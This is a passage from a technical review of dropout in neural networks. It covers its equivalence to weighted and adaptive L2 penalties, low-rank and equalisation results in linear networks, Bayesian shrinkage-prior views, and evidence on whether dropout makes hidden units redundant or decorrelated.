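The formula describes an average over all masks, but training uses only a limited number of them. Clara and colleagues prove that gradient descent with dropout and a fixed learning rate never converges to the minimum of the penalised loss, because some randomness always remains. The running average of the weights does converge to that minimum. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) derives the same weighted L2 penalty by following the training process for a linear model in which each effective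 weight is a difference of two squares.

It is less clear how much of the penalty's effect a short training run gets. *ALLoRA* (Huang and Balestriero, 2024) studied dropout in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small low-rank update to each weight matrix. Huang and Balestriero compared the loss averaged over sampled dropout masks with its theoretical expectation, and found the average a poor estimate even after hundreds of draws, including at a dropout rate of 0.05. They conclude that in short fine-tuning runs dropout adds more noise than regularisation. Their comparison doesn't settle the question, because it measures only the value of the loss, and training on a noisy loss can still move the weights in the right direction on average.

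The penalty also weakens in wide layers, because the factor $\lambda/k$ goes to zero as the number of copies grows at a fixed dropout rate. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) shows a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of growing width. The penalty remains in only two of the limiting regimes, and one of them requires the keep probability to fall in proportion to one over the width. In that regime, training with dropout is asymptotically equivalent to training without it and adding the penalty directly to the loss.

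### Classification and rare features

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to a family of models that includes logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no targets. Logistic regression turns the sum $z=\sum_jw_jx_j$ into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a label $t$ of 0 or 1, its loss is $-tz+\ln(1+e^z)$. Dropout doesn't change the average of $z$, or therefore the average of the first term. The second term is convex, so noise in $z$ can only raise its average. That increase is the penalty, and it doesn't depend on the label.

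Wager and colleagues approximate the curve by a parabola around the noise-free $z$. Summed over examples $i$, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2w_j^2.$$

The new factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and close to 0 when the prediction is confident. A weight therefore adds nothing to the penalty on examples where its input is zero, and little on examples where the model is confident. This allows a word that appears in few documents but clearly identifies their topic to keep a large weight. Wager and colleagues call the penalty adaptive because it amounts to an L2 penalty on inputs rescaled by an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the loss curves as each weight changes. *Dropout Regularization in Extended Generalized Linear Models based on Double Exponential Families* (2023) extends the result to models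 that also predict the spread of the data, and *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) argues more generally that dropout is a regulariser based on Fisher information.

A simulation tested the prediction about rare features using 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. After training on 75 examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples with an active useful feature, compared with 66% for L2. Over all test examples, dropout reached 55% and L2 reached 53%, because most examples had no active useful feature.

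The simulated features were active in groups of ten, always with the same sign. This matters because, as Wager and colleagues note, dropout favors rare, informative features only when they are "positively co-adapted" with others, so that together they produce a confident prediction. Much like the copies, these features are partial substitutes that push the output the same way. This differs from co-adaptation in the 2012 sense, where a feature is useless without its partners.

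On six text-classification tasks, logistic regression with the approximate penalty beat L2 by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points without sampling any masks. Because the penalty does not depend on labels, the researchers could also estimate it from unlabelled text, which raised accuracy further on five tasks and lowered it on the sixth.

### The exact penalty for classification

The parabola fails when the noise is large. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, analysed the exact penalty for logistic regression. For two copies with value 1 and $\lambda=1$, the weights from the earlier example give:

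| Weights | Parabola | Exact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and −9 | 17.8 | 4.39 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.048 |

The order is the same as for squared loss. The exact penalty for the cancelling weights is much lower than the parabola's estimate, but still high enough to rule them out. A model with all its weights at zero has a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ and no penalty, so training will never settle on weights whose loss and penalty add up to more than that.

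Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty on a single non-zero weight stays below $(1-\theta)\ln 2$ however large the weight becomes, whereas an L1 or L2 penalty would grow without limit. When the mask removes the input, the model predicts even odds, for a loss of $\ln 2$, and when the mask keeps it, a large weight does no harm. With two weights, the penalty stays bounded if their contributions have the same sign on every example, but goes to infinity as both weights grow if the signs are opposite on some example. At $\theta=0.5$, when both inputs are positive and one has a positive weight, raising the other's weight from zero reduces the penalty. Helmbold and Long interpret these results as support for the idea that dropout limits co-adaptation and encourages features to share responsibility for a prediction.

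They also constructed data on which this preference does harm. Suppose there are 126 inputs and the correct label is always positive. One input is $+1$ in 90% of examples and $-1$ in the rest. Of the other 125, a random 63 are $+1$ and 62 are $-1$, so a majority vote among them is always right. Mild L2 regularisation learns the majority vote and makes no errors. But the majority is only one input, so a random mask easily reverses the vote. Dropout at $\theta=0.5$ therefore puts too much weight on the single good input and gets at least 10% of examples wrong. On another constructed dataset, dropout makes no errors and L2 gets at least one in seven examples wrong.

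### Deep networks

In networks with hidden layers, dropout no longer behaves like a penalty on weights in several respects. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, studied ReLU networks trained with squared loss and dropout at $\theta=0.5$ on every input and hidden unit.

Negative weights that cancel positive ones can reduce the dropout loss. Helmbold and Long's simplest task has two training examples: the target is 1 when all inputs are 1, and 0 when all are 0. A network can fit these without negative weights, but with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every network that minimises the dropout loss has some. Helmbold and Long construct one from groups of hidden units. In each group, unit $i$ gives weight 1 to input $i$ and weight −1 to every earlier input, so when the inputs are all 1, it is active only if input $i$ is the first one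 the mask keeps. Exactly one unit per group is then active unless the mask removes every input, so the output doesn't depend on how many inputs survive. With 64 inputs, a network without negative weights has a dropout loss of at least 0.0004, while the loss of the constructed network approaches $2^{-65}$ as its hidden layers widen.

They present this as a counterpoint to the claim that dropout discourages co-adaptation, since the negative weights work only in combination. But the construction also makes full use of redundancy, because any one surviving input is enough. Averaging copies reduces the noise in proportion to $1/k$, while this code reduces it exponentially but requires precise coordination among the weights. In 1,000 training runs on a small version of the task, the network trained with dropout ended up with more negative weights than its counterpart without dropout in 584 runs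 and fewer in 338. The tendency is real but modest, and counting signs doesn't show whether gradient descent found anything like the construction.

The loss with dropout minus the loss without it can also be negative. In a network with inputs 1 and −1, two hidden ReLU units and all weights equal to 1, both hidden sums are 0 and so is the output. If the target is 8, the squared error is 64. Some masks remove only the negative input, which makes both hidden sums positive, and the average error over all masks falls to 54. This can't happen in logistic regression. In deep networks the difference also depends on the labels, so unlabelled data can't be used to estimate it the way Wager and colleagues did.

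Helmbold and Long describe networks whose weights are all at most 1 but whose output grows exponentially with depth. In these networks, the dropout penalty also grows exponentially with depth, while the weight-decay penalty grows only polynomially because it depends on the individual weights and not on their combined output.

Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing those in another by the same constant changes neither the network's output nor its dropout loss, as long as any biases are rescaled to match. The dropout penalty in a network with a hidden layer therefore can't depend on the size of a unit's incoming or outgoing weights separately, only on their product. The same rescaling does change the weight decay penalty.

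## Why dropout evens out the weight norms of hidden units

For a linear network with one hidden layer, the dropout penalty has a short exact formula. Such a network has no nonlinear function between its layers, so it computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of its two weight matrices. Many pairs of weight matrices have the same product, but their dropout penalties can differ.

### The penalty with one hidden layer

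Suppose a network with $r$ hidden units computes the output $y=UV^\top x$ from the input $x$. Row $i$ of $V^\top$, written $v_i$, holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $i$, and column $i$ of $U$, written $u_i$, holds its outgoing weights. The norm $\|u_i\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared outgoing weights.

Hidden unit $i$ outputs $h_i=v_i\cdot x$, and dropout multiplies this by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $\lambda$. Each output of the network is then a linear regression on the hidden units' outputs, so the one-layer penalty applies with $h_i$ in place of the inputs. For output $k$ it is $\lambda\sum_i u_{ki}^2\,\mathbb E[h_i^2]$. Adding up the outputs gives

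$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^r\|u_i\|^2\,\mathbb E[h_i^2].$$

Now assume whitened inputs: every input has mean square 1, and the product of any two different inputs averages to zero. The cross terms in $\mathbb E[(v_i\cdot x)^2]$ vanish, which leaves $\|v_i\|^2$, and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^r\|u_i\|^2\|v_i\|^2.$$

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) derive this formula in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* for squared loss and a target $Mx$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix. Real inputs such as pixels are not white, so the root mean square of the unit's output replaces $\|v_i\|$, and the results below hold for that quantity.

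When multiplied out, the penalty is the sum of the squared products of the two weights on each path from an input through a hidden unit to an output. Mianjy and colleagues point out that this sum is the square of an existing measure, the path regulariser, which limits the complexity of the functions a network can fit regardless of its width. They take this as support for using dropout in networks with far more weights than training examples.

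### Equal products

Write $c_i=\|u_i\|\|v_i\|$ for the product of unit $i$'s two norms. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

$$\sum_i c_i^2\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2,$$

with equality only when all the $c_i$ are the same. For a given total, the penalty is therefore smallest when every hidden unit has the same product. A network with this property is equalised.

The products are constrained because the network still has to compute its function. Mianjy and colleagues prove that any linear network with $r$ hidden units can be rewritten as an equalised network with $r$ hidden units that computes the same function. They also prove that every global minimum of the dropout loss is equalised.

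The proof uses singular values. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each of which turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs with a certain strength. The strengths are the singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$. The network's function is also a sum of $r$ pieces, one per hidden unit, with strengths $c_i$. The strengths of the pieces can't add up to less than the nuclear norm of the whole, so

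$$\lambda\sum_i c_i^2\;\ge\;\frac\lambda r\,\|UV^\top\|_*^2.$$

The equalised form in the first theorem reaches this lower bound. A network that isn't equalised has a penalty above the bound, so switching it to the equalised form would lower the penalty without changing the function it computes.

We can build the equalised form by giving each singular direction its own hidden unit, dividing its strength evenly between incoming and outgoing weights, and then mixing the hidden units until all their norms match. When $r$ is a power of two, the same mixing works for every function: each new unit combines all the old ones with coefficients that are equal up to sign.

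Suppose the target matrix $M$ multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1, and the network has two hidden units. If each unit carries one input, the products of the units' incoming and outgoing weight norms are 3 and 1, and the penalty is $(9+1)\lambda=10\lambda$. In the equalised form, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors are both $(1.22,0.71)$ for unit 1 and both $(-1.22,0.71)$ for unit 2. Both products are then 2, and the penalty is $8\lambda$. The table gives the squared error for each mask at $\theta=0.5$, where $\lambda=1$.

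| Units kept | One input per unit | Equalised |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Only unit 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Only unit 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

The gain comes from masks that keep only one unit. When each unit carries one input, such a mask doubles one signal and deletes the other. In the equalised network, the surviving unit passes on both signals at the right strength but also sends some of each to the wrong output.

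### Rotating and rescaling the hidden units

In a linear network trained without dropout, the loss depends only on the product $UV^\top$. Replacing $U$ by $UQ$ and $V$ by $VQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation ($QQ^\top=I$), leaves this product unchanged, since $UQQ^\top V^\top=UV^\top$. Each hidden unit now outputs a mixture of the old units' outputs, and the outgoing weights undo the mixing. The individual neurons are therefore an arbitrary choice of axes, and the loss is the same whether a signal is carried by one neuron or by a mixture of several.

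Individual neurons have a meaning under dropout because the mask can remove each one separately, so a rotation can change the penalty, as it did from $10\lambda$ to $8\lambda$ in the example.

Dropout gives individual neurons only a limited meaning, though. With three or more hidden units, there is usually a continuous family of rotations that equalise the network, and all of them have the same penalty. Dropout therefore determines how much each neuron carries but not what it carries. If the two strengths in the example had been equal, the network with one input per unit would already have been equalised. The argument also applies only to linear networks. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation generally changes the function of a ReLU network, and the neurons in such a network have a meaning even without dropout.

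By contrast, multiplying a unit's outgoing weights by a positive constant and dividing its incoming weights by the same constant leaves $c_i$ and the penalty unchanged. So dropout doesn't equalise the outgoing norms or the incoming norms separately. An equalised network can have one unit with outgoing norm 10 and incoming norm 0.2 and another with outgoing norm 1 and incoming norm 2, since the product is 2 for both.

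Unlike dropout, weight decay balances the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit, because for a given product of $\|u_i\|$ and $\|v_i\|$, the sum $\|u_i\|^2+\|v_i\|^2$ is smallest when the two norms are equal. But it doesn't even out the norms across units, because rotating the hidden units doesn't change the total, which is 8 for both networks in the example. Dropout and weight decay are compatible, because the equalised form in the first theorem is also balanced.

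Mianjy and colleagues' strongest result on whether training finds an equalised network is for autoencoders in which $U=V$, where every local minimum is equalised, however low the dropout rate. If two units have different norms, a small rotation between them moves weight from the larger to the smaller, which lowers the penalty without changing the loss. The researchers also trained general linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units. The loss reached its theoretical minimum, and the variance of the products $c_i$ fell to zero, faster with stronger noise. The data were synthetic and met the assumptions of the theorems, so these runs confirm the mathematics but don't show how far it extends beyond those assumptions.

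### Which weights even out

Switching off hidden unit $i$ removes column $i$ of $U$, so each output loses one entry from its row of $U$. The dropout noise adds a penalty of $\lambda\sum_i u_{ki}^2\|v_i\|^2$ for output $k$, which is smaller when the output relies a little on many hidden units than when it relies heavily on one. Dropout therefore spreads each output's reliance across the entries of its row.

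The penalty does not push the entries within a column to be equal, because it depends on column $i$ only through its norm. Outgoing weights of $(2,0)$ and $(1.41,1.41)$ give the same penalty. In the equalised example, the columns $(1.22,0.71)$ and $(-1.22,0.71)$ have equal norms, but the entries within each column remain unequal.

Dropout on the inputs, unlike dropout on the hidden units, spreads a unit's incoming weights across the inputs because it removes columns of $V^\top$.

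The theorems don't imply that the entries are equal, even along a row. All outputs share the same hidden units, and only the units' totals $c_i$ have to match, so a unit may matter a lot to one output and hardly at all to another.

### Many units, few directions

Since the equalised form reaches the lower bound, finding the best network reduces to finding the best function, a matrix $A$ that minimises

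$$\|M-A\|_F^2+\frac\lambda r\|A\|_*^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The solution has the same directions as $M$ but subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value and sets to zero any that would turn negative. If $\rho$ singular values survive, the amount is

$$\frac{\lambda(\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_\rho)}{r+\lambda\rho}.$$

For the example, with singular values 3 and 1:

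| Keep probability $\theta$ | Hidden units $r$ | Amount subtracted | Singular values that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 and 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.6 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.6 and 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.04 | 2.96 and 0.96 |

In the third row, the weaker direction has disappeared, leaving the function with a single direction. Both hidden units carry it with identical weights, $(1,0)$ in and $(1,0)$ out, so the information is spread over all the units but concentrated in one direction. Whenever the best function has one direction, the best network consists of $r$ copies of the same unit, apart from rescaling. Copying is therefore optimal in this model, although Srivastava and colleagues called it a poor solution.

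A network with one output is always in this situation, and its best function is the target divided by $1+\lambda/r$. This is the earlier formula for $k$ identical inputs in linear regression, with hidden units in place of the inputs.

How much width weakens the low-rank effect depends on how many directions the function needs. If the function uses all $r$, the amount subtracted is $1-\theta$ times the average singular value, at any width. If it uses only a few directions in a very wide layer, the amount is close to zero.

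Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2018), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, found the same penalty when approximating a data matrix by a product $UV^\top$ while dropping random columns of both factors. Replacing each column of both factors with two copies, each divided by $\sqrt2$, keeps the product the same and halves the penalty. At a fixed dropout rate, repeating this can therefore bring the penalty as close to zero as desired if the width is unlimited. To prevent this, they made the noise strength grow in proportion to the width. They set the parameter that controls this growth to 0.9, which gives a keep probability of 0.47 for 10 columns and 0.05 for 160, the latter far below the values used in practice.

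In one simulation, the data were a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 10 plus noise. Dropout with a fixed keep probability of 0.9 hardly changed the rank of the solution, but dropout with a width-dependent rate recovered the true rank.

A test on real data supports the same conclusion. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (*Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, 2020) used dropout to predict film ratings from MovieLens, a set of 10 million ratings by 72,000 people. They tried dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4 at five widths. The last two columns give the root mean square error on test ratings. For training without dropout, the error given is the lowest at any point in the run.

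| Width $r$ | Best dropout rate | $\lambda/r$ | Error with dropout | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.0037 | 0.781 | 0.794 |
| 70 | 0.3 | 0.0061 | 0.776 | 0.790 |
| 110 | 0.3 | 0.0039 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| 150 | 0.4 | 0.0044 | 0.772 | 0.786 |
| 190 | 0.4 | 0.0035 | 0.772 | 0.784 |

As the width grew sixfold, the best rate rose and $\lambda/r$ stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts if the best amount of shrinkage is the same at every width. This is at most weak evidence, because the grid of rates is coarse and neighbouring rates often gave nearly the same error.

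### Deeper and nonlinear networks

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the analysis to linear networks with any number of hidden layers. The penalty gains a term for every set of layers that can lose units at the same time. All these terms are unaffected by rescaling one layer against another. The squared nuclear norm is still a lower bound, and for $k$ hidden layers of width $d$ its coefficient changes from $\lambda/r$ to

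$$\Big(1+\frac\lambda d\Big)^k-1,$$

which rises with depth and falls with width. The penalty meets the bound exactly when the network is equalised, which in a deep network means that every combination of units along the way carries an equal share.

Mianjy and Arora could not show that every function of a deep linear network has an equalised form. Rank-one functions do, and dropout leads to a rank-one function if the noise is strong enough and the largest singular value is far enough above the second. In their experiments, higher dropout rates shrank the singular values further and lowered the rank. The surviving values shrank by different amounts, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty would shrink them all by the same amount.

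Part of the derivation carries over to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, because the formula $\lambda\sum_i\|u_i\|^2\,\mathbb E[h_i^2]$ doesn't depend on the hidden units being linear. Arora and colleagues start from this formula. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it favours networks in which $\|u_i\|$ times the root mean square of the unit's output is the same for all units. This is only a tendency, because a ReLU network can't rotate its hidden units freely, so an equalised form of a given function may not exist.

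The link to path regularisation is also weaker. For whitened inputs with a symmetric distribution, the ReLU penalty is half the sum over paths, because a ReLU blocks half of a symmetric signal. For other inputs, the penalty may barely constrain the weights. Arora and colleagues construct an example in which the weights can be arbitrarily large while the penalty stays small, because the penalty reflects only the activity that the data produce.

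They conclude that dropout does prevent co-adaptation, contrary to Helmbold and Long's counterexamples, but they define co-adaptation as a few units dominating the network's output. In networks that distinguished handwritten 4s from 7s, their measure of this improved as the dropout rate rose and worsened as the layers grew wider. Plain gradient descent also tended towards even contributions. The measure doesn't show whether units depend on each other. The earlier pair with cancelling errors would get a perfect score because both units contribute equally, although each is harmful without the other.

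The evidence that dropout favours few directions in nonlinear networks is mostly experimental. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) reports that higher dropout rates lowered the rank of activations in the first and last layers of a ResNet, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout makes the incoming weights of hidden units cluster in a few isolated directions. Units that share a direction are nearly copies of each other, as in the linear network with a single direction. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied a nonlinear model whose units eventually specialise on different parts of the task when trained without dropout. They showed that the units never specialise when the probability of keeping a unit is below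 a critical value.

In practice, these effects may disappear in very wide networks. According to *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, the penalty remains in the limit of infinite width only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to one over the width, which makes training too slow to be practical. At larger learning rates, dropout amounts to computing the full network's gradient and applying it to a random subset of the neurons. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of bounded, smooth units, so the result may not hold for deep ReLU networks.

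### A shared scale for each unit's weights

We can also describe the effect of dropout as a prior, the probability distribution a Bayesian assigns to the weights before seeing any data. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2019), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, start with an independent Gaussian prior on every weight. Noise on a hidden unit multiplies all its outgoing weights by the same random number, which is independent of the weights. Each weight is then a Gaussian with a random scale, and the unit's whole column of outgoing weights (a row in the paper's notation) shares that scale. A unit's outgoing weights therefore tend to be large together or small together.

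Dropout's zeros and ones give a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which a whole column of weights is exactly zero with probability $1-\theta$ and Gaussian otherwise. Statisticians use such priors to decide which variables belong in a regression. The equivalence between dropout noise and this prior is exact for networks of any depth and any nonlinear function, but ordinary dropout training optimises only a lower bound on the objective that the prior implies.

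In an earlier paper, *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks*, Nalisnick, Anandkumar and Smyth (2015) estimated each unit's scale from the data and derived the penalty that such noise places on the weights. The penalty falls when weights go to zero or when they have a large variance given the data, which means that quite different values would fit about as well. The paper's summary is that weights become "either sparse or invariant to rescaling".

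Spreading a signal over many units makes the output less sensitive to rescaling any one weight. If 10 units share a signal equally, doubling the weight on one of them changes the output by only a tenth, because the other nine still carry the rest. If one unit carries the whole signal, doubling its weight doubles the output.

Sparsity is also consistent with the low-rank result if it refers to directions, because dropout removes the weak directions of a function and spreads the strong ones over the units. The two accounts conflict if sparsity refers to whole units. At the optimum of the linear network every product $c_i$ is equal, so dropout does not permanently switch off some units and keep others. The difference probably arises because the 2015 derivation fits a separate scale for each unit, as variable selection does. Ordinary dropout uses the same keep probability for every unit throughout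 training and does not select units to discard.

The derivation also requires continuous noise, so it doesn't strictly cover dropout, which uses Bernoulli noise. To support extending it to dropout, Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the means and variances of weights from networks trained with and without Bernoulli noise. They also tested a pruning rule based on the theory, which keeps a weight if its mean size plus its standard deviation is large. The usual rule divides the mean size by the standard deviation, and so discards weights with a large variance. On three datasets, the new rule could remove at least 20% more of the weights before the test error rose sharply. This supports treating high-variance weights as robust, but it doesn't show that dropout made them robust.

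There is less direct evidence for the shared scale. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) compared weight maps of small networks trained on the Boston housing data. With an explicit shared-scale prior, all of a unit's weights shrank together. Ordinary dropout produced some of this structure and also shrank weights strongly across the entire matrix.

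## Whether dropout makes neurons independent or redundant

The results so far suggest that dropout favors redundant neurons over independent ones. Of the three pairs of units compared earlier, the perfectly correlated copies did best under dropout, and in a linear network with one output the optimum consists entirely of copies. This conflicts with the common description of dropout as a way to make neurons independent of one another. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) defines co-adaptation as units relying on one another to fit the training data and "thus becoming highly correlated". On this view, dropout should lower the correlation between units.

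Zhang, Zhang and Li (2018), in *Removing the Feature Correlation Effect of Multiplicative Noise*, argue that multiplicative noise of any kind, including dropout, makes features more correlated, because a sum of noisy inputs is more reliable when the inputs agree.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of a sum

Take one receiving unit and write $a_j=w_jx_j$ for the contribution of input $j$ to its sum. Dropout multiplies each contribution by a random factor $m_j$ with mean 1 and variance $\lambda$, so the sum has two parts:

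$$y=\sum_j a_j+\sum_j (m_j-1)\,a_j.$$

The left part is the signal and the right part is noise. Making a single contribution larger doesn't help, since its noise grows in proportion. The sum as a whole can still become more reliable. Its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the signal over the examples, divided by the mean square of the noise. Expanding the variance gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac1\lambda\left[1+\frac{2\sum_{j<k}\mathbb E[a_ja_k]-\big(\mathbb E\big[\sum_j a_j\big]\big)^2}{\sum_j\mathbb E[a_j^2]}\right].$$

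The sum over pairs is positive when contributions rise and fall together and negative when they offset each other. The squared term subtracts the average of the signal, because a constant part of the signal adds noise but no information about the example.

If the contributions average zero and are uncorrelated, the bracket equals 1 and the ratio is $1/\lambda$, however many inputs there are. Only agreement raises it. At $\lambda=1$, with all signals having mean 0 and $s$ having variance 1:

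| Inputs to the sum | Variance of signal | Variance of noise | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units with cancelling errors, weight 0.5 each | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| One unit that outputs $s$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two unrelated units of variance 1, weight 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two copies of $s$, weight 0.5 each | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ten copies of $s$, weight 0.1 each | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The units' contributions to the next layer have to agree, but their activations may have opposite signs. A unit that outputs $-s$ is as good as a second unit that outputs $s$, because the next layer can give it a negative weight. Noise therefore favours strong correlations of either sign between activations.

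Zhang and colleagues assume in their model that training maximises this ratio. Training actually minimises the loss, and when a task needs many features, ten different noisy features may give a lower loss than one feature copied ten times. The formula gives the direction of the noise's effect, but only an experiment can show how large the effect is in trained networks.

### Noise without the pressure to agree

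To isolate the effect, Zhang and colleagues built a training method that keeps the noise but removes the pressure towards agreement. The forward pass adds the noise as usual. The backward pass treats the noise part of each sum as a constant, so the gradient no longer pushes the weights to reduce it. With this change alone, training did not converge, because the gradient always pushed towards a larger signal when the noise was held constant. They solved this with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's sum to a fixed mean and variance over the batch.

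Their main test network, a 16-layer classifier for the CIFAR images, was a residual network without the shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. In every layer but the first, they computed the correlation between each pair of feature maps (the outputs of the layer's filters) and averaged the absolute values. They drew the noise from a uniform distribution, though Bernoulli and Gaussian noise had performed about as well in preliminary runs.

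Ordinary multiplicative noise gave slightly higher correlations than no noise, on both datasets. The corrected noise gave much lower ones. The test errors, in per cent, were:

| Noise | 16-layer, CIFAR-10 | 16-layer, CIFAR-100 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 19.22 | 3.68 | 19.29 |
| Ordinary | 3.76 | 18.08 | 3.59 | 18.60 |
| Corrected | 3.41 | 17.55 | 3.02 | 17.09 |

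In the 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correction improved the result by more than the noise alone had. Lower correlation may not be the cause, though, because a network that can't learn to average the noise away also trains under stronger noise, which may regularise it more. A variant that added noise only once every two layers left higher correlations than the version in the table, but had almost the same error on CIFAR-10 (3.44%). On CIFAR-100, its error was 18.16%, no better than with ordinary noise.

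The corrected networks also had lower correlations than networks trained without noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that multiplicative noise strongly encourages units to differ, but that the pressure towards agreement normally hides this. If so, dropout pushes correlation both up and down, and the small increase they measured is the net effect.

The increase doesn't occur in every network. In language models built from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network that reads text one word at a time, the hidden units had an average correlation below 0.1 even with dropout. Replacing dropout with the corrected noise did not significantly improve these models.

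### Redundant and synergistic information

Correlation only detects linear relationships between pairs of units. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) instead measured how much information each pair of neurons in one layer gives about the state of the next layer. They split this information into three parts: redundant information, which is available from either neuron alone; synergistic information, which is available only from the two together; and unique information, which is available from only one of them.

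Proca and colleagues trained tiny networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Each network learned one of two tasks on a pair of input bits. In COPY, the correct output is the first bit. In XOR, it depends on whether the bits differ, so neither bit alone carries any information about the output.

Dropout made the hidden layers more redundant on both the COPY and XOR tasks. XOR needs synergy between the two input bits, but once a network has computed the answer, it can store that answer in several neurons. Dropout also reduced the information that COPY networks took from their input, which Proca and colleagues attribute to the networks discarding the irrelevant second bit. On XOR, where both bits matter, the amount of information from the input stayed about the same.

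They then permanently removed neurons from the trained networks in order of average synergy with the rest of the layer. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially on XOR. Networks trained with more dropout could lose more of their low-synergy neurons without harm. The dropout networks kept working on COPY until more than half of their neurons were gone, but still failed quickly on XOR once the synergistic neurons were removed. So dropout added redundancy, but the networks still depended on cooperating neurons when the task required cooperation.

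The other experiments changed the tasks. In a simulated 3D world, an agent first learned to find a reward whose position depended on the XOR of two wall types. Adding a third wall type to the rule significantly increased the network's synergy, although the agent never mastered the new task. Synergy stayed the same when only the walk to the reward became longer.

Recurrent networks with two sets of inputs gave a similar result. In each task, the network judged which of two stimuli was stronger, and a pair of tasks used either the same input set or different ones. Networks trained on two interleaved tasks with different input sets had more synergy than networks trained on two tasks with the same input set. Networks that learned the tasks one after the other forgot part of the first and had less synergy. Learning several tasks can therefore increase synergy, while dropout increases redundancy.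 Proca and colleagues did not vary both in the same experiment, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

### Incoming weights that line up

The clustering of incoming weights that Zhang and Xu observed, which they call condensation, is duplication in an extreme form.

A small example shows why the dropout penalty favors redundant units. Suppose a network with one output and two ReLU units must output 2 on each of two training examples. In one solution, unit 1 contributes 2 on the first example and 0 on the second, and unit 2 does the reverse. In another, both units contribute 1 on both examples. Both solutions fit perfectly, but the sum of squared contributions, which sets the penalty, is 8 for the first and 4 for the second. The penalty is smallest when each unit supplies half of the target on every example. For ReLU units active on both examples, this makes the incoming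 weights parallel.

Zhang and Xu prove a version of this for networks with a single input, one hidden ReLU layer and an added linear term. Suppose such a network fits every training point, and two units that switch on in the same direction do so at different points between the same two neighbouring training inputs, away from the edge of the data. Then an arbitrarily small change to the weights can lower the penalty while preserving the fit.

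The researchers trained networks with 1,000 hidden units from a starting scale at which weights normally hardly move. Without dropout, the weights stayed near their random starting values, but with dropout they gathered in a few directions. The weights also gathered when the researchers switched dropout on only after the network had fitted the data, and when they replaced the masks with the penalty formula. Noise from training on two examples at a time did not clearly gather the weights, so the cause seems to be the specific penalty that dropout imposes, not randomness in general.

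In the examined layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it took fewer directions, relative to the number of units, to come close to every unit's incoming weights with dropout than without it.

Zhang and Xu attribute better generalisation to condensation. When a 1,000-unit network had to learn a function produced by a two-unit network with six free parameters, it did well with dropout once it had more than six training examples, but badly without dropout. Zhang, Zhang and Li, by contrast, regard correlated features as wasted capacity. Both views can be right, because duplication makes a wide network behave like a narrow one, which helps when the target is simple and hurts when the task could use the extra units.

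### Evidence that dropout makes units less alike

Mori and Mignacco give the clearest case of dropout reducing a harmful correlation. In their simplest model, a "student" network with two hidden units learns from labels that a "teacher" network with one hidden unit generates, plus random label noise. Every training example is new. Each student unit's incoming weights have a part that points along the teacher's weights and a remainder that reflects noise from random inputs and labels. The units' errors add up in the output if both have the same remainder, but partly cancel if the remainders are unrelated.

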